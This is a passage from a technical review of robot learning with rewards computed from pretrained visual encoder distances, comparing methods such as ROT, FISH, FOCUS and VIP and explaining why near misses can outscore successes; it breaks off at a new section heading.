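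In simulation, ROT also beat a reinforcement learning agent that received the environment's own reward but had no demonstrations. When Haldar and colleagues started that agent from the same cloned policy and gave it the same cloning term, ROT only came close to matching it. ROT's advantage over a hand-written reward therefore seems to come from the expert's actions rather than from the distances being a better reward.

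Two of the real tasks, pressing a switch and a hard version of putting a peg in a box, went much worse than the others. Haldar and colleagues suggest that the camera couldn't show success clearly. A peg behind the box looks much like a peg inside it, so a near miss and a success earn nearly the same reward.

### FISH

FISH, the later method from the same group that averaged 93% on nine real tasks, protects its starting policy in a simpler way. The starting policy never changes. The second policy, which learns the corrections, takes in the encoded image and the proposed action $a^b$ and outputs a correction $a^r$. The robot executes the sum

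$$a = a^b + a^r.$$

Reinforcement learning adjusts only the correction, so a bad critic can't erase the original behaviour. The starting policy doesn't have to be a neural network. On some robots it replays the recorded actions, and on others it looks up the most similar demonstration frames. Researchers can also limit the correction to certain directions of movement, which reduces the search and keeps the robot out of positions where it might damage something.

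Neither ROT nor FISH uses an off-the-shelf encoder, but FISH keeps its encoder frozen during practice. Haldar and colleagues found that freezing it made training more stable and improved results.

In the FISH experiments, ROT succeeded in only 24% of trials on average and never succeeded on five of the nine tasks, including opening a door and opening a drawer. The conditions were harder than in the earlier tasks, where its success rate was 90.1%. ROT had at most 20 minutes of practice instead of an hour, and either the objects or the robot's starting position relative to them varied. A cloning term may hurt here because it pulls the policy towards actions that were right for the demonstrated position. When Haldar and colleagues added a similar adaptive penalty to FISH's corrections, success fell from 90% to 40% on flipping a bagel and from 80% to 40% on picking up a dollar bill, with ten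 trials behind each figure.

### FOCUS and gradients through the simulator

All of these learners treat the reward as a number returned after an action, so they have to try different actions to find out which ones raise it. *FOCUS*, published in October 2026, uses a differentiable simulator, which can also calculate how a small change in the action would change the reward.

FOCUS works with simulator states and uses no images or pretrained encoder. Its local matching compares 32 steps of the agent's behaviour with eight stretches of the expert's, and weights each stretch by its transport cost $\ell_k$:

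$$w_k = \frac{e^{-\ell_k/0.5}}{\sum_j e^{-\ell_j/0.5}}.$$

With only two stretches, at costs of 0.5 and 1.5, the weights would be 0.88 and 0.12. The weighted costs give a reward for each step, and a critic $V$ estimates what the agent will earn after the 32 steps. The policy then maximises

$$\sum_{t=0}^{31}\gamma^t r_t + \gamma^{32}\,V(s_{32})$$

by following the derivative of this sum back through the transport plan, the simulator's physics and the policy network. The derivative includes the effect of later actions on earlier rewards. Within the 32 steps, FOCUS can therefore use the very dependence that confuses an ordinary critic.

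The experiments covered four simulated walking and running tasks, one of which used a model of a human lower body driven by 152 muscles. The table gives the return after a fixed amount of practice as a share of the expert's return, averaged over six runs. The middle column shows the best result from standard reinforcement learning algorithms (SAC and PPO) on the same transport rewards.

| Task | FOCUS | Same rewards, no gradients | Chang and colleagues' method |
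|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.988 | 0.922 | 0.934 |
| Ant | 0.899 | 0.216 | 0.883 |
| Humanoid | 0.934 | 0.243 | 0.010 |
| Muscle-driven humanoid | 0.912 | 0.118 | 0.002 |

On the two humanoids, a reward that had looked nearly useless was good enough to learn from with a different optimiser. A failed training run is therefore weak evidence against a distance reward. The gradients may not explain the whole improvement, though, because FOCUS also differs from the standard learners in its critic and other settings. Its advantage also shrinks on some measures. When training was limited to three hours instead of a fixed number of steps, another gradient-based method reached 1.001 on Ant, while FOCUS reached 0.920.

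The scaling of the reward also made a large difference. With squared distances, the plain negative cost gave returns near zero on every task except Hopper, while the reward $e^{-\text{cost}}$ gave 0.816 on Humanoid. With cosine distances, the exponential reward reached only 0.363 on Humanoid, while a logarithmic reward that magnifies differences between very good matches reached 0.934. These rewards all rank single steps by cost in the same order, but their sums over an attempt can rank whole attempts differently.

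Such derivatives aren't available for a real drawer or a real camera. FOCUS also hasn't been shown to work on tasks with a beginning and an end. In a repeating gait, it makes sense to imitate nearly any stretch of the expert's motion next, which isn't true of opening a drawer.

### Stuck, or rewarded for failure

An agent that fails on a distance reward may be stuck, unable to find the successful behavior that would earn it more. Or failure may earn more than success, in which case the agent is hacking the reward. Better exploration or a better starting policy can help a stuck agent, but will only make a reward-hacking agent hack the reward more thoroughly.

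A simple check is to compare the total reward of a known successful attempt with that of the agent's failed attempts. The arm with its gripper below the handle is stuck, because going around the handle would earn more total reward by the end of the attempt. The basketball agent is mostly stuck too. Sweeping the ball away earns more than lifting and dropping it, but an exact copy of the expert would have a transport cost of zero and earn more than either. If the ball starts in a different place than in the video, the agent can't reproduce the expert's images exactly, and moving an empty gripper along the expert's path could earn more than a real success.

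Published results often don't allow this check. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, agents that received only a success signal solved door-lock in 86.2% of attempts. Without that signal, agents rewarded with plain optimal transport succeeded in 3.0% of attempts, and those rewarded with TemporalOT in 33.4%. Ordinary exploration can evidently find the solution, so the distance reward led the agents away from it. We can't tell whether they were stuck or had found a failure that gave more reward than success without the reward totals for both outcomes. The opposite happened on basketball, where agents succeeded in 0% of attempts with the success signal alone and 94.4% with TemporalOT.

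### What happens when the planner searches harder

Ma and colleagues ran a more direct test, with a planner that chose actions only by distance to a goal image. They compared existing encoders with their own, VIP, which they trained on videos of people so that distances would track progress. The closest competitor was R3M, which learned from the same videos partly by placing frames that are close in time near each other. The others were CLIP and two ImageNet encoders, one trained on labels and one with MoCo. All the encoders were ResNet-50s, so they differed mainly in how they were trained.

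The test used 12 tasks in a simulated kitchen, three camera positions and three random seeds, which makes 108 runs for each encoder. The arm started either near the object, with 50 steps to finish, or above the edge of the stove, with 100. At each step, the planner did the following:

1. It sampled 32 sequences of 12 actions.
2. It ran each sequence in the simulator itself, so its predictions were perfect.
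3. It added up the falls in feature distance along each sequence, so the score depended only on how close the last frame was to the goal image.
4. It combined the sequences, giving more weight to those with higher scores, carried out the first action and planned again.

This planner solved about 30% of the tasks with VIP, which was the only encoder to make real progress from the farther starting position. When Ma and colleagues let the planner sample more sequences at each step, success rose to 44% with VIP but often fell with R3M and the label-trained ResNet.

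A larger search is more likely to find sequences that the encoder scores wrongly. Suppose that one random sequence in 500 ends in a frame that the encoder wrongly places closer to the goal than the result of any useful move. The planner chooses such a sequence whenever it samples one, which happens at about 6% of steps with 32 samples and about 64% with 512.

More samples could also hurt a planner that is merely stuck, because they reduce the noise that sometimes gets it out of a dead end. With less noise, the planner settles at the lowest feature distance it can reach within its 12 steps and stays there. Ma and colleagues' measurements of the arm's position suggest a worse problem for some encoders, which is that the reward favored moving away from the goal. With several encoders, the arm ended up farther on average from its pose in the goal image than it had started, even though the planner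 chose actions to reduce the feature distance.

The kind of video used for training doesn't explain VIP's lead, because MoCo and a masked autoencoder performed much worse when Ma and colleagues trained them on the same human videos. Results with the masked autoencoder did improve with more samples, so even a poor reward can give better results under a stronger search.

### Counting the steps at which the distance rises

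A goal-image reward has a local optimum wherever every small movement increases the distance, even though the task isn't finished. One rough way to look for such places is to play a successful video and count the steps at which the distance to its last frame goes up instead of down. At each of these steps, the difference reward would penalise the expert. On Ma and colleagues' real-robot demonstrations, the shares were:

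| Encoder | Steps at which distance rises |
|---|---|
| VIP | 24.3% |
| R3M | 32.3% |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet labels) | 36.6% |
| MoCo | 38.0% |
| CLIP | 43.8% |

In a 50-frame video, the distance would rise about 12 times with VIP and 21 times with CLIP. A distance that changed at random would rise at about half the steps, so CLIP's distance gives very little information about progress from one frame to the next.

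Counting rises is a limited measure because it treats them all alike. The robot recorded 25 frames per second, so neighbouring frames are nearly identical and a little noise can turn a small fall into a small rise. Such a rise needn't affect a planner that looks 12 steps ahead, but one that lasts 20 steps will. Ma and colleagues therefore also measured the size of the changes, and found that VIP had about 20% more small improvements than R3M and far fewer large jumps in either direction.

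### The same distances with other learners

An agent that learns over many attempts might escape local optima that trap a planner. Ma and colleagues tested this with a policy gradient method, training each policy for 500,000 steps from the near start or a million from the far one. When VIP supplied both the policy's input and the reward, average success was 40%, well above that of the other encoders. This figure somewhat overstates performance because it counts the best test result reached so far at each point in training.

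When they replaced the distance with a reward for success alone, the agent solved none of the tasks, even when its policy received the true state of the simulator instead of images. The kitchen tasks are too hard to solve by accident, so even a flawed distance could give the agent feedback before its first success, which a perfect success signal couldn't do.

They also tried the reward on a real arm, but only to weight recorded actions in behaviour cloning. They trained the policy on about 20 demonstrations per task and weighted each action in proportion to $e^{\tau r}$, where $r$ is the fall in feature distance at that step and $\tau$ is a constant. Actions that brought the arm closer to the goal image therefore counted for more.

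With VIP features, this raised success from 50% to 100% on closing a drawer and from 20% to 90% on folding a towel. The drawer data also included 20 failed attempts. R3M features raised success on the drawer from 10% to 80%, even though the same encoder had misled the stronger planner, but success on the towel stayed at zero. Each figure comes from only ten trials, but the R3M drawer result makes sense. The reward could only be used to select among recorded actions, so the policy had few opportunities to exploit the encoder's mistakes.

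### Rewards inside a learned world model

Practice on a real robot is slow, so some researchers train the policy inside a world model that predicts the next camera images. Since these images come with no reward, something has to score them. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WorldArena 2.0*, compared three ways to do so on two simulated tasks, pressing a bell and adjusting a bottle:

- The similarity reward is the LPIPS similarity between a predicted image and an image of the finished task.
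- The trained reward comes from a small network that learned from 3,000 simulator trajectories.
- The third reward comes from a general vision-language model, which judges a sequence of predicted images without any training on the task.

The policy was a vision-language-action model that had already learned from 1,000 expert trajectories. Jin and colleagues improved it with GRPO inside each of seven world models and then tested it in the real simulator. Averaged over the seven, the success rates were:

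| Training | Pressing the bell | Adjusting the bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Expert trajectories only | 43.8% | 55.1% |
| World model, vision-language reward | 57.6% | 60.3% |
| World model, LPIPS similarity | 60.7% | 60.9% |
| World model, trained reward | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| Real simulator, its own reward | 87.3% | 78.9% |

A reward based only on similarity to a goal image did slightly better than the vision-language model and only slightly worse than a reward trained on the task. The choice of world model mattered more than the choice of reward. With the similarity reward, success on the bell task ranged from 50.8% to 72.1% depending on the world model the policy trained in.

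This is an easier test of the reward than Ma and colleagues' planner, because the policy already succeeded about half the time and the reward only had to refine it. Each result also comes from a single training run, and Jin and colleagues reported the version of the policy from training that did best on the simulator's own test for success. If a policy first improved and then began to exploit the similarity reward, the table would show only its best performance. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that exploitation during training remains possible, and they use the similarity results only to check how much their ranking of world models depends on the reward.

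A policy trained in a learned world model can exploit the model's errors as well as flaws in the reward. An action that makes the model generate an image of a pressed bell earns a high similarity, whether or not it would press a real bell. The 27-point gap on the bell task between training with the similarity reward and training in the real simulator could come from the world models' errors as much as from the reward, because the two kinds of training use different rewards and only the first uses a world model.

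## Which pretrained encoders give useful distances

The same frozen encoder can give different distance rewards for the same video, depending on which layer researchers read, whether they merge the vectors for different parts of the image, and how they scale the numbers before comparing them.

### Layers, patches and scaling

A ResNet processes an image in successive blocks. Early blocks respond mostly to edges and textures, and the last block responds to larger shapes and objects. Parisi and colleagues had combined features from several layers for their policy inputs, but Hu and colleagues took features only from the last block of each ResNet, so their ranking of encoders doesn't show whether an earlier layer would give better rewards.

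A vision transformer (ViT), the other common design, cuts the image into square patches and computes a vector for each. It usually adds a class token, an extra vector that summarises the whole image. From a 224-pixel image, the small version of DINOv2 produces 256 patch vectors of 384 numbers each. To get a single vector, researchers can take the class token, average the patch vectors (mean pooling), or join the class token and this average end to end. *Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the joined vector and describes it as DINOv2's standard feature for training linear classifiers.

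Pooling can erase the position of an object. Suppose a patch of wall has the vector $(1,0)$, the patch with the drawer handle has $(0,1)$, and the image has one handle patch and 255 wall patches. The average is $(255/256,\ 1/256)$ wherever the handle is, so the pooled distance stays at zero as the drawer opens. Comparing patch by patch detects the movement, but the distance is the same whether the handle has moved by one patch or ten, because two patches change either way. This is the same problem as with the white column of pixels. It is less severe with real encoders, because each patch vector also carries some information about its position and surroundings.

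The planner DINO-WM searches for actions whose predicted outcome has DINOv2 features close to those of a goal image. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) reports that DINO-WM succeeded more often with patch features than with one global vector.

Whether patch vectors or the class token work better may depend on the encoder. *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026) used whichever gave each encoder the better policy, which was patch vectors for DINOv2 and SigLIP but the class token for MVP, a masked autoencoder intended for robots. A comparison that uses the same pooling for every encoder can therefore put some of them at a disadvantage.

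Scaling matters because Euclidean distance gives more weight to features that vary more. If one feature typically differs by 10 between frames and another by 0.1, the first contributes 10,000 times as much to the squared distance. Standardising, which divides each feature by its standard deviation, makes their contributions about equal. This helps if the second feature tracks the drawer but hurts if it is only noise.

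Published methods also differ in how they scale features before measuring distances. *Sparse Planning in Visual World Models via Cost Gradients* (2026) uses DINOv2 features without further scaling. *Wan-R1* (2026), which rewards a video generator for matching a reference robot video, first scales each frame's vector to length 1.

### Information that a distance doesn't reveal

A feature vector can contain all the information a policy needs even when distances between vectors are a poor measure of progress towards the goal. Suppose an encoder outputs two numbers, how far the drawer is open and the strength of a shadow, and the goal image has the vector $(1,0)$. An open drawer in shadow has the vector $(1,3)$, at a distance of 3 from the goal. A closed drawer without the shadow has the vector $(0,0)$, at a distance of 1. A policy could read how far the drawer is open from the first number,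 but a reward based on distance would be higher for the closed drawer.

This is possible with any number of features. Suppose a linear readout $w^\top z$ gives the drawer's opening, and we transform all the vectors with an invertible matrix $A$, so that $z' = Az$ and $g' = Ag$. The readout $w' = (A^{-1})^\top w$ recovers the opening from the new vectors exactly as well as before. The squared distance, however, becomes

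$$\|z'-g'\|_2^2 = (z-g)^\top A^\top A\,(z-g),$$

which can rank the frames quite differently. In the example, multiplying the first number by 10 moves the closed drawer to a distance of 10 and leaves the open one at 3, which is the right order. Training a linear readout therefore shows whether the information is present, but can't show whether the distances are any good.

### Fourteen encoders, three uses

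Hu and colleagues tested whether an encoder that is good for one purpose is also good for others. They used each of 14 frozen encoders, nine ResNet-50s and five ViTs, in three ways on the same 21 manipulation tasks. Eight tasks came from Meta-World, eight from the Robosuite simulator, and five from a simulated kitchen.

| Use of the encoder | Expert data per task | What trains the policy | Outcome |
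|---|---|---|---|
| Input for reinforcement learning | None | Hand-written reward, 3 million steps | No stable ranking |
| Input for behaviour cloning | Up to 25 or 50 demonstrations | Expert actions | R3M best, VICRegL close behind |
| Source of the reward | One demonstration | Transport reward and cloning, 1 million steps | MoCo v2, VICRegL and DINO among the best, MAE near zero |

They measured success over 100 attempts after each training run. Their summary score is the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the results and averages the rest.

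With reinforcement learning on a hand-written reward, the results depended heavily on chance. CLIP did extremely well on Meta-World but came last on Robosuite. When Hu and colleagues repeated the Meta-World experiment with different random seeds, R3M's success rate changed by about 25 percentage points. They found that reliably comparing two encoders would take at least 40 training runs per task, but they had six.

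Behaviour cloning gave more consistent results. R3M, which was trained on videos of people for use in robotics, did best over the 21 tasks. VICRegL came close even though it was trained only on ImageNet photographs.

The ranking changed again when the encoders supplied the reward. The successful encoders had learned to give similar vectors to different views of the same image, such as two crops of one photograph. R3M reached only 25%, the second-worst result. DenseCL and PixPro, which learn to match small regions of two views, also did poorly. VICRegL learns to match both regions and whole images, so learning local features doesn't seem harmful if the encoder also learns global ones.

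Hu and colleagues conclude that learning to match views matters more for rewards than the amount or type of training data. That is plausible, because matching views trains the distances directly, unlike filling in missing pixels. But the encoders also differed in architecture and training images, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of view matching.

Each encoder supplied both the reward and the policy's input, so a low score could come from a poor input rather than a poor reward. This is unlikely for R3M, which was the best input for behaviour cloning, but it could explain part of MAE's failure.

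Hu and colleagues' result for R3M also conflicts with tests by Ma and colleagues, in which R3M came second, behind VIP and ahead of MoCo. Ma and colleagues measured Euclidean distance to a goal image, whereas Hu and colleagues used cosine distances in a transport plan and trained with ROT. An encoder that works well with one kind of distance reward may be mediocre with another.

### Comparing the rewards before blaming the policy

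To find out why the encoders differed, Hu and colleagues plotted the distance reward against Meta-World's hand-written reward at each step of one attempt. The two should rise together if the distance reflects progress. On the two tasks they show, the correlation was strong with MoCo v2, weaker with R3M, and nearly absent with MAE. But they recorded these attempts after training. A policy that has learned nothing may stay near its starting point, where the hand-written reward barely changes, which alone could weaken the correlation.

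Their second diagnostic avoids that problem because it needs no trained policy. They computed the transport plan between two expert videos of the same door-opening task and displayed its weights as an image, with larger weights brighter. Since both experts go through the same stages at about the same speed, the bright cells should lie near the diagonal. They did with MoCo v2, but with MAE the weight was spread out, as if each frame of one video were about equally similar to every frame of the other.

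Hu and colleagues also found that, across encoders, accuracy on a standard image-recognition test, nearest-neighbour classification, correlated with success when the encoder supplied the reward ($r = 0.91$). The test gives a new photograph the most common label among the labelled ImageNet photographs with the closest feature vectors. MAE reached only 27.4% accuracy.

This correlation makes sense, because nearest-neighbour classification also relies on distances without learning how to weight the features. Hu and colleagues trained a linear readout, which does learn weights, to estimate 57 numbers from the kitchen images, including joint angles and object positions. The readout's error instead predicted success at behaviour cloning, and encoders with lower errors tended to give better cloned policies ($r = -0.78$).

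The correlation of 0.91 covers only the encoders trained on ImageNet, of which there are at most ten. It leaves out R3M, VIP, CLIP and an encoder trained on video. MAE was far below most others on both measures, and one such outlier can raise a correlation considerably. Nearest-neighbour accuracy is a reasonable way to reject a bad encoder, but there is much less evidence that it helps to choose between two good ones.

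### Vectors crowded into a narrow cone

Hu and colleagues suggest that MAE fails because its feature vectors are anisotropic, meaning that they point in nearly the same direction. Researchers had previously described this problem in language models. Hu and colleagues did not measure the directions of MAE's vectors to test this hypothesis.

If a closed drawer has the vector $(1,0)$ and an open one has $(0,1)$, their cosine distance is 1. Adding a component that is 10 for every image gives $(10,1,0)$ and $(10,0,1)$. Their cosine similarity is $100/101$, so the distance falls to about 0.0099. The vectors still distinguish the two drawers perfectly, but the large shared component brings their cosine distance close to zero.

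Small distances can also blur a transport plan. Take two videos, each with one closed-drawer frame and one open-drawer frame, and let $\delta$ be the distance between the two kinds of frame. The solution puts a weight of

$$\frac{1/2}{1+e^{-\delta/\varepsilon}}$$

on each correct pairing. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this is 0.50 for $\delta = 1$, so the plan uses only correct pairings. For $\delta = 0.0099$ it is 0.27, compared with 0.23 for each wrong pairing. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.0005 would bring the first weight back to 0.50. A blurred plan is therefore weak evidence that the features lack information about progress, unless $\varepsilon$ suits the size of the distances.

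If a shared component were MAE's only problem, subtracting the average feature vector would fix it. In the example, the average is $(10, 0.5, 0.5)$, and subtracting it leaves two vectors that point in opposite directions. Euclidean distance wouldn't need this correction, since it is $\sqrt2$ with or without the shared 10. But Ma and colleagues used Euclidean distance, and their masked autoencoder still gave poor rewards. This suggests that a shared component isn't the whole explanation, though the comparison is loose because they trained their autoencoder on different images.

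### Newer encoders

All 14 encoders that Hu and colleagues compared date from 2022 or earlier. Evidence on newer encoders comes from scattered tests, few of which train a robot policy on a reward computed from the encoder's features.

A larger network of the same kind seems to help only up to a point. With TemporalOT, Fu and colleagues found that ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 features gave similar final performance, while the smaller ResNet-18 did worse. They conclude that a reasonably good encoder is usually enough. They varied only the size of the network, so their result doesn't contradict the large differences that Hu and colleagues found between training methods.

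Replacing DINOv2 with DINOv3 also made little difference in *CodingDINO* (2026), where a model writes code to reproduce a picture or animation and is rewarded when the result looks like the original. The researchers repeated the reinforcement learning stage with DINOv2, DINOv3 and both together, and measures of the results' appearance differed by no more than 0.02. Adding depth information helped more, especially with geometry and moving scenes. The experiment tests the encoders as sources of reward, but without a robot or a sequence of physical actions.

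Liu and colleagues, who reward a robot arm for following generated videos, judged DINOv3 more harshly, calling it unsuitable for similarity rewards. They compared generated frames of a drawer opening with real frames taken one, three or five time steps apart. Similarity should fall as the spacing grows, but DINOv3's similarity maps hardly changed. With their own encoder, similarity fell much more clearly.

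They judged DINOv3 from these maps alone and did not train a policy on its rewards. Their method gives credit when similarity passes fixed thresholds, typically 0.85 and 0.98, so it needs similarities that cover a wide range. A reward that only needs frames in the right order could work with a much narrower range.

For DINOv2 and V-JEPA 2, the most informative comparison comes from planning. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, trained the same kind of predictor on the features of five frozen encoders. They then tested whether distances could pick out good actions on four Meta-World tasks, opening and closing a door and a drawer:

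1. They started from a point in a successful demonstration and took the expert's next five control steps, plus 100 random action sequences of the same length.
2. The predictor estimated the features that would follow from each sequence.
3. They scored each sequence by its smallest cosine distance to a later frame of the demonstration.
4. They counted how many random sequences scored better than the expert's. A useless distance would put half of them ahead.

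The table shows the farthest target, in control steps, at which no more than 5%, 10% or 20% of the random sequences beat the expert on average. The tested targets were up to 20 steps ahead.

| Encoder | What it learned to do | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Match views of images | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | Predict features of hidden video | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Predict features of hidden video | 5 | 5 | 10 |
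| VideoMAEv2 | Fill in missing video pixels | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| VideoPrism | Match videos with text | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The ranking of the encoders depended on the test. DINOv2 did best when the expert's actions were compared with random ones, but came fourth when they were compared with slightly altered versions of themselves. When a planner controlled the robot, DINOv2 was better for distant targets and V-JEPA 2.1 was better for targets five steps away. VideoMAEv2 was the worst of the three encoders in that experiment, which fits the earlier failures of masked autoencoders.

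Alrasheed and colleagues' results also show that more spread-out distances aren't always more useful. For targets 20 steps ahead, the scores of the random sequences varied relatively more with VideoMAEv2 than with DINOv2. But with VideoMAEv2, 52% of the random sequences beat the expert, about what a useless distance would give, compared with 21% with DINOv2. So a map with little contrast, like the one for DINOv3, doesn't prove that an encoder orders the frames badly.

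Some of the failures at long range would happen with any encoder. Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the predictor with the real simulator, and the feature distance with the true distance of the hand and objects from their target positions. Success still fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five to twenty steps away. Their planner looked only five steps ahead. An agent trained over whole attempts doesn't have that limit, so these results may understate how useful the same distances would be as rewards.

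Other comparisons involving V-JEPA 2 gave mixed results. In *DUET-DINO* (2026), planners built on DINOv3 outperformed those built on V-JEPA 2. *DUET-DINO* also searched a wrist camera's images for patches similar to one on the target object. DINOv3 mostly found related parts of the object, while V-JEPA 2's matches were noisier. But V-JEPA 2 gave better rewards than ImageBind when Fei and colleagues compared whole clips.

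There is less evidence on SigLIP than on the other three newer families, little more than the noisy reward curves from Huey and colleagues' humanoid tasks. None of these studies compares DINOv2, DINOv3, SigLIP and V-JEPA 2 by training robot policies on their frame-by-frame distances under the same conditions, so none updates Hu and colleagues' ranking.

### Frozen encoders as policy inputs

Recent work shows more clearly which frozen features a policy should take as input. In *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026) trained agents to find an object, such as a bed, in simulated houses. They changed each house's appearance but kept its floor plan and the object's position, then tested the agents without further training. The table shows success rates for three encoders with the same learning algorithm, averaged over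 five houses and five training runs per house.

| Policy input | Original house | New surfaces, lighting and sky | New objects as well | Added clutter as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 92% | 72% | 65% | 66% |
| I-JEPA | 90% | 47% | 39% | 39% |
| MAE | 92% | 35% | 27% | 26% |

The encoders seemed equally good until they were tested in different houses. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that "frozen features are not interchangeable". The comparison between I-JEPA and MAE is the fairest, since they share an architecture and differ only in their pretraining objective, whereas DINOv2 is a larger model that was pretrained on more images.

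The agents in this experiment received a hand-written reward of 10 for success and 1 for each metre closer to the object, with a small penalty for every step, so the experiment doesn't test rewards based on feature distances. Its results can be misleading for choosing a reward encoder, because a policy can learn to use features that make poor rewards. MAE scored 92% in the original houses, but its features were nearly useless for rewards in Hu and colleagues' tests.

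The same caution applies to *One Phase Is Enough* (2026), which compares seven frozen encoders, including versions of DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, as inputs for inserting a peg. A small DINOv3 model did slightly better than the others in simulation and much better than the next two in 30 trials per encoder on a real robot.

### Checks before training

Since no encoder is best in every test, it makes sense to try the distances on the task itself before spending a training run on them. A few successful videos and some failures are enough for most of these checks:

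1. Film the scene with nothing moving and measure the distances between frames. If they are as large as the distances between neighbouring stages of the task, noise will hide small steps of progress.

2. Compare two successful videos. For each frame of one, find the nearest frame of the other. The matches should move forward through the second video, apart from pauses. If they don't, try another layer, keep the patches separate, or subtract the average feature vector. For a transport reward, also inspect the plan, with $\varepsilon$ on the scale of the measured distances.

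3. Compare the distances with something measurable, such as how far the drawer is open. A rank correlation works well, because it depends only on order. In *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026), the correlation between a feature distance and the gripper's true distance from its goal was 0.50 over 5,561 planning decisions. At that level, the feature distance carries real information but will often put two positions in the wrong order.

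4. Compare different actions from the same starting point. Alrasheed and colleagues found that the distance to the target fell almost steadily along expert videos, even though it often failed to distinguish good actions from bad ones when the target was far away. In a simulator, we can run the expert's next few actions, slightly altered versions and random ones, then see which end closest to the target. This needs no learned predictor.

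5. Compute the full reward for a success, an arm that never moves, and a near miss, using the same matching rule and discount factor as in training. If either failure earns more than the success, change the reward before training the policy.

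## Visual differences that matter too much or too little

A near miss can earn a higher reward than a success because feature distance depends on how far each visual change moves the features, and pretraining didn't tie that movement to the change's importance for the task. A peg in its hole and a peg leaning beside it may differ in a few dozen pixels, while differences in the arm's appearance can change thousands of pixels without affecting the outcome.

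### One patch of peg, forty patches of arm

A vision transformer with 16-pixel patches cuts a 224-pixel image into 14 × 14 = 196 patches. With mean pooling, the feature vector is

$$\bar z = \frac{1}{196}\sum_{i=1}^{196} z_i.$$

Suppose, as a simplification, that every visible change to a patch shifts its vector by the same $v$. If the peg fills one patch, a change in that patch moves the average by $v/196$. If the arm fills 40 patches and a different pose changes all of them, the average moves by $40v/196$. The arm's pose therefore counts 40 times as much as the peg under Euclidean distance, and 1,600 times as much under squared distance.

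Suppose one final frame shows the peg in the hole, but a slightly different arm pose changes 10 patches relative to the goal image. In another, the arm matches the goal image exactly, but the peg is still outside the hole. The successful frame is 10 times as far from the goal image as the failed one, so the failed one earns the higher reward.

Real encoders are usually less extreme. If the arm's 40 patches shifted in unrelated directions, the shifts would partly cancel in the average, and the arm would count about $\sqrt{40} \approx 6.3$ times as much as the peg. Euclidean distance computed patch by patch gives the same factor. A transformer's patch vectors also carry information from the rest of the image, so a peg dropping into its hole can alter more than one of them. These corrections only reduce how much more the arm counts, and don't give the peg extra weight for its importance to the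 task.

### Near misses

An object held just above a container looks a lot like one resting in it. A camera at the side might show a difference of one or two patches, and a camera overhead might show even less. The real robot that Haldar and colleagues trained had the same problem with a peg behind a box. The bank of successful endings that Schaffer and colleagues propose doesn't help if the encoder places the held object close to those successes.

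Near misses become more of a concern once training starts, because a policy can learn to produce them more often. *CriticHack* (2026) measured this on a drawer task with rewards from trained visual models. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and acted on the wrong object in 14.1%. All five training runs with the reward model Robometer raised both rates. Five runs with the simulator's completion signal raised success at least as much, without increasing wrong-object failures. Three runs with another reward model, RoboReward-8B, also raised both rates.

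This is only indirect evidence about frozen distances. A goal image shows which drawer should be open, so a distance to that image might handle this particular mistake better. But anyone who looked only at the success rate in these experiments would have concluded that the visual reward was working.

Other sensors can catch some near misses. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) looked for false successes among simulated attempts that the robot's automatic check had marked as successful. Joint readings revealed nearly all of them on a transfer task but only some on an insertion task, where reliable detection required vision. Camera images can therefore contain evidence of a failed insertion even if a distance gives it too little weight.

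### Image pairs that CLIP finds alike

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched two large photograph collections for pairs of images with nearly identical CLIP features (cosine similarity above 0.95) but different DINOv2 features (below 0.6). If one image of such a pair were the goal and the reward were cosine similarity minus 1, the other image would receive more than −0.05 with CLIP and less than −0.4 with DINOv2.

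They wrote 300 questions about 150 of these pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% correctly. The differences fell into nine patterns, including an object's orientation, its state, and its position relative to other things.

Tong and colleagues then gave ten CLIP-type encoders 15 pairs for each pattern. An encoder got credit for a pair only if it matched both images to the right captions, which random guessing would do 25% of the time. The table shows four of the ten:

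| Encoder | State | Position | Orientation | All nine patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, ViT-L | 20.0% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 19.3% |
| SigLIP | 53.3% | 20.0% | 26.7% | 37.8% |
| DFN, ViT-H | 73.3% | 26.7% | 20.0% | 39.3% |
| EVA02, 5 billion parameters | 66.7% | 26.7% | 13.3% | 33.3% |

The later encoders are much better at recognising an object's state, which a reward for opening a drawer depends on. They are still close to chance on position and orientation, which matter for placing a cup or inserting a peg. Each pattern has 15 pairs, so a single pair changes the score by 6.7 points.

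The caption test is only indirect evidence about distances between images, since an encoder could fail it because of how it represents the text. The pairs also don't show that DINOv2 makes fewer mistakes overall, because the search kept only pairs that DINOv2 told apart. A search for pairs that DINOv2 confuses and CLIP doesn't might find many.

Later work improved CLIP's scores by training it further. *un²CLIP* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) attached a frozen image generator to CLIP and adjusted the encoder so that the generator could reproduce each picture more accurately from its feature vector. The average score rose from 19.3% to 32.6%, but the orientation score fell from two pairs out of 15 to none, so adding detail to the features doesn't necessarily add the detail a given task needs. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025), which trains on edited images and long captions, also reports a substantial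 improvement on the same benchmark.

Two images can also get similar vectors without looking alike. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) started from a white canvas and searched for images whose vectors matched a chosen target. The images showed nothing recognisable, yet their cosine similarity to the target was higher than that of genuine matching images. This worked on both DINOv3 and CLIP. A robot can't put arbitrary pixels in front of its camera, so it is unlikely to find such images by accident. A policy trained inside a learned world model may find them more easily, because the model can generate pictures that no real scene would produce.

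### Camera angle and starting layout

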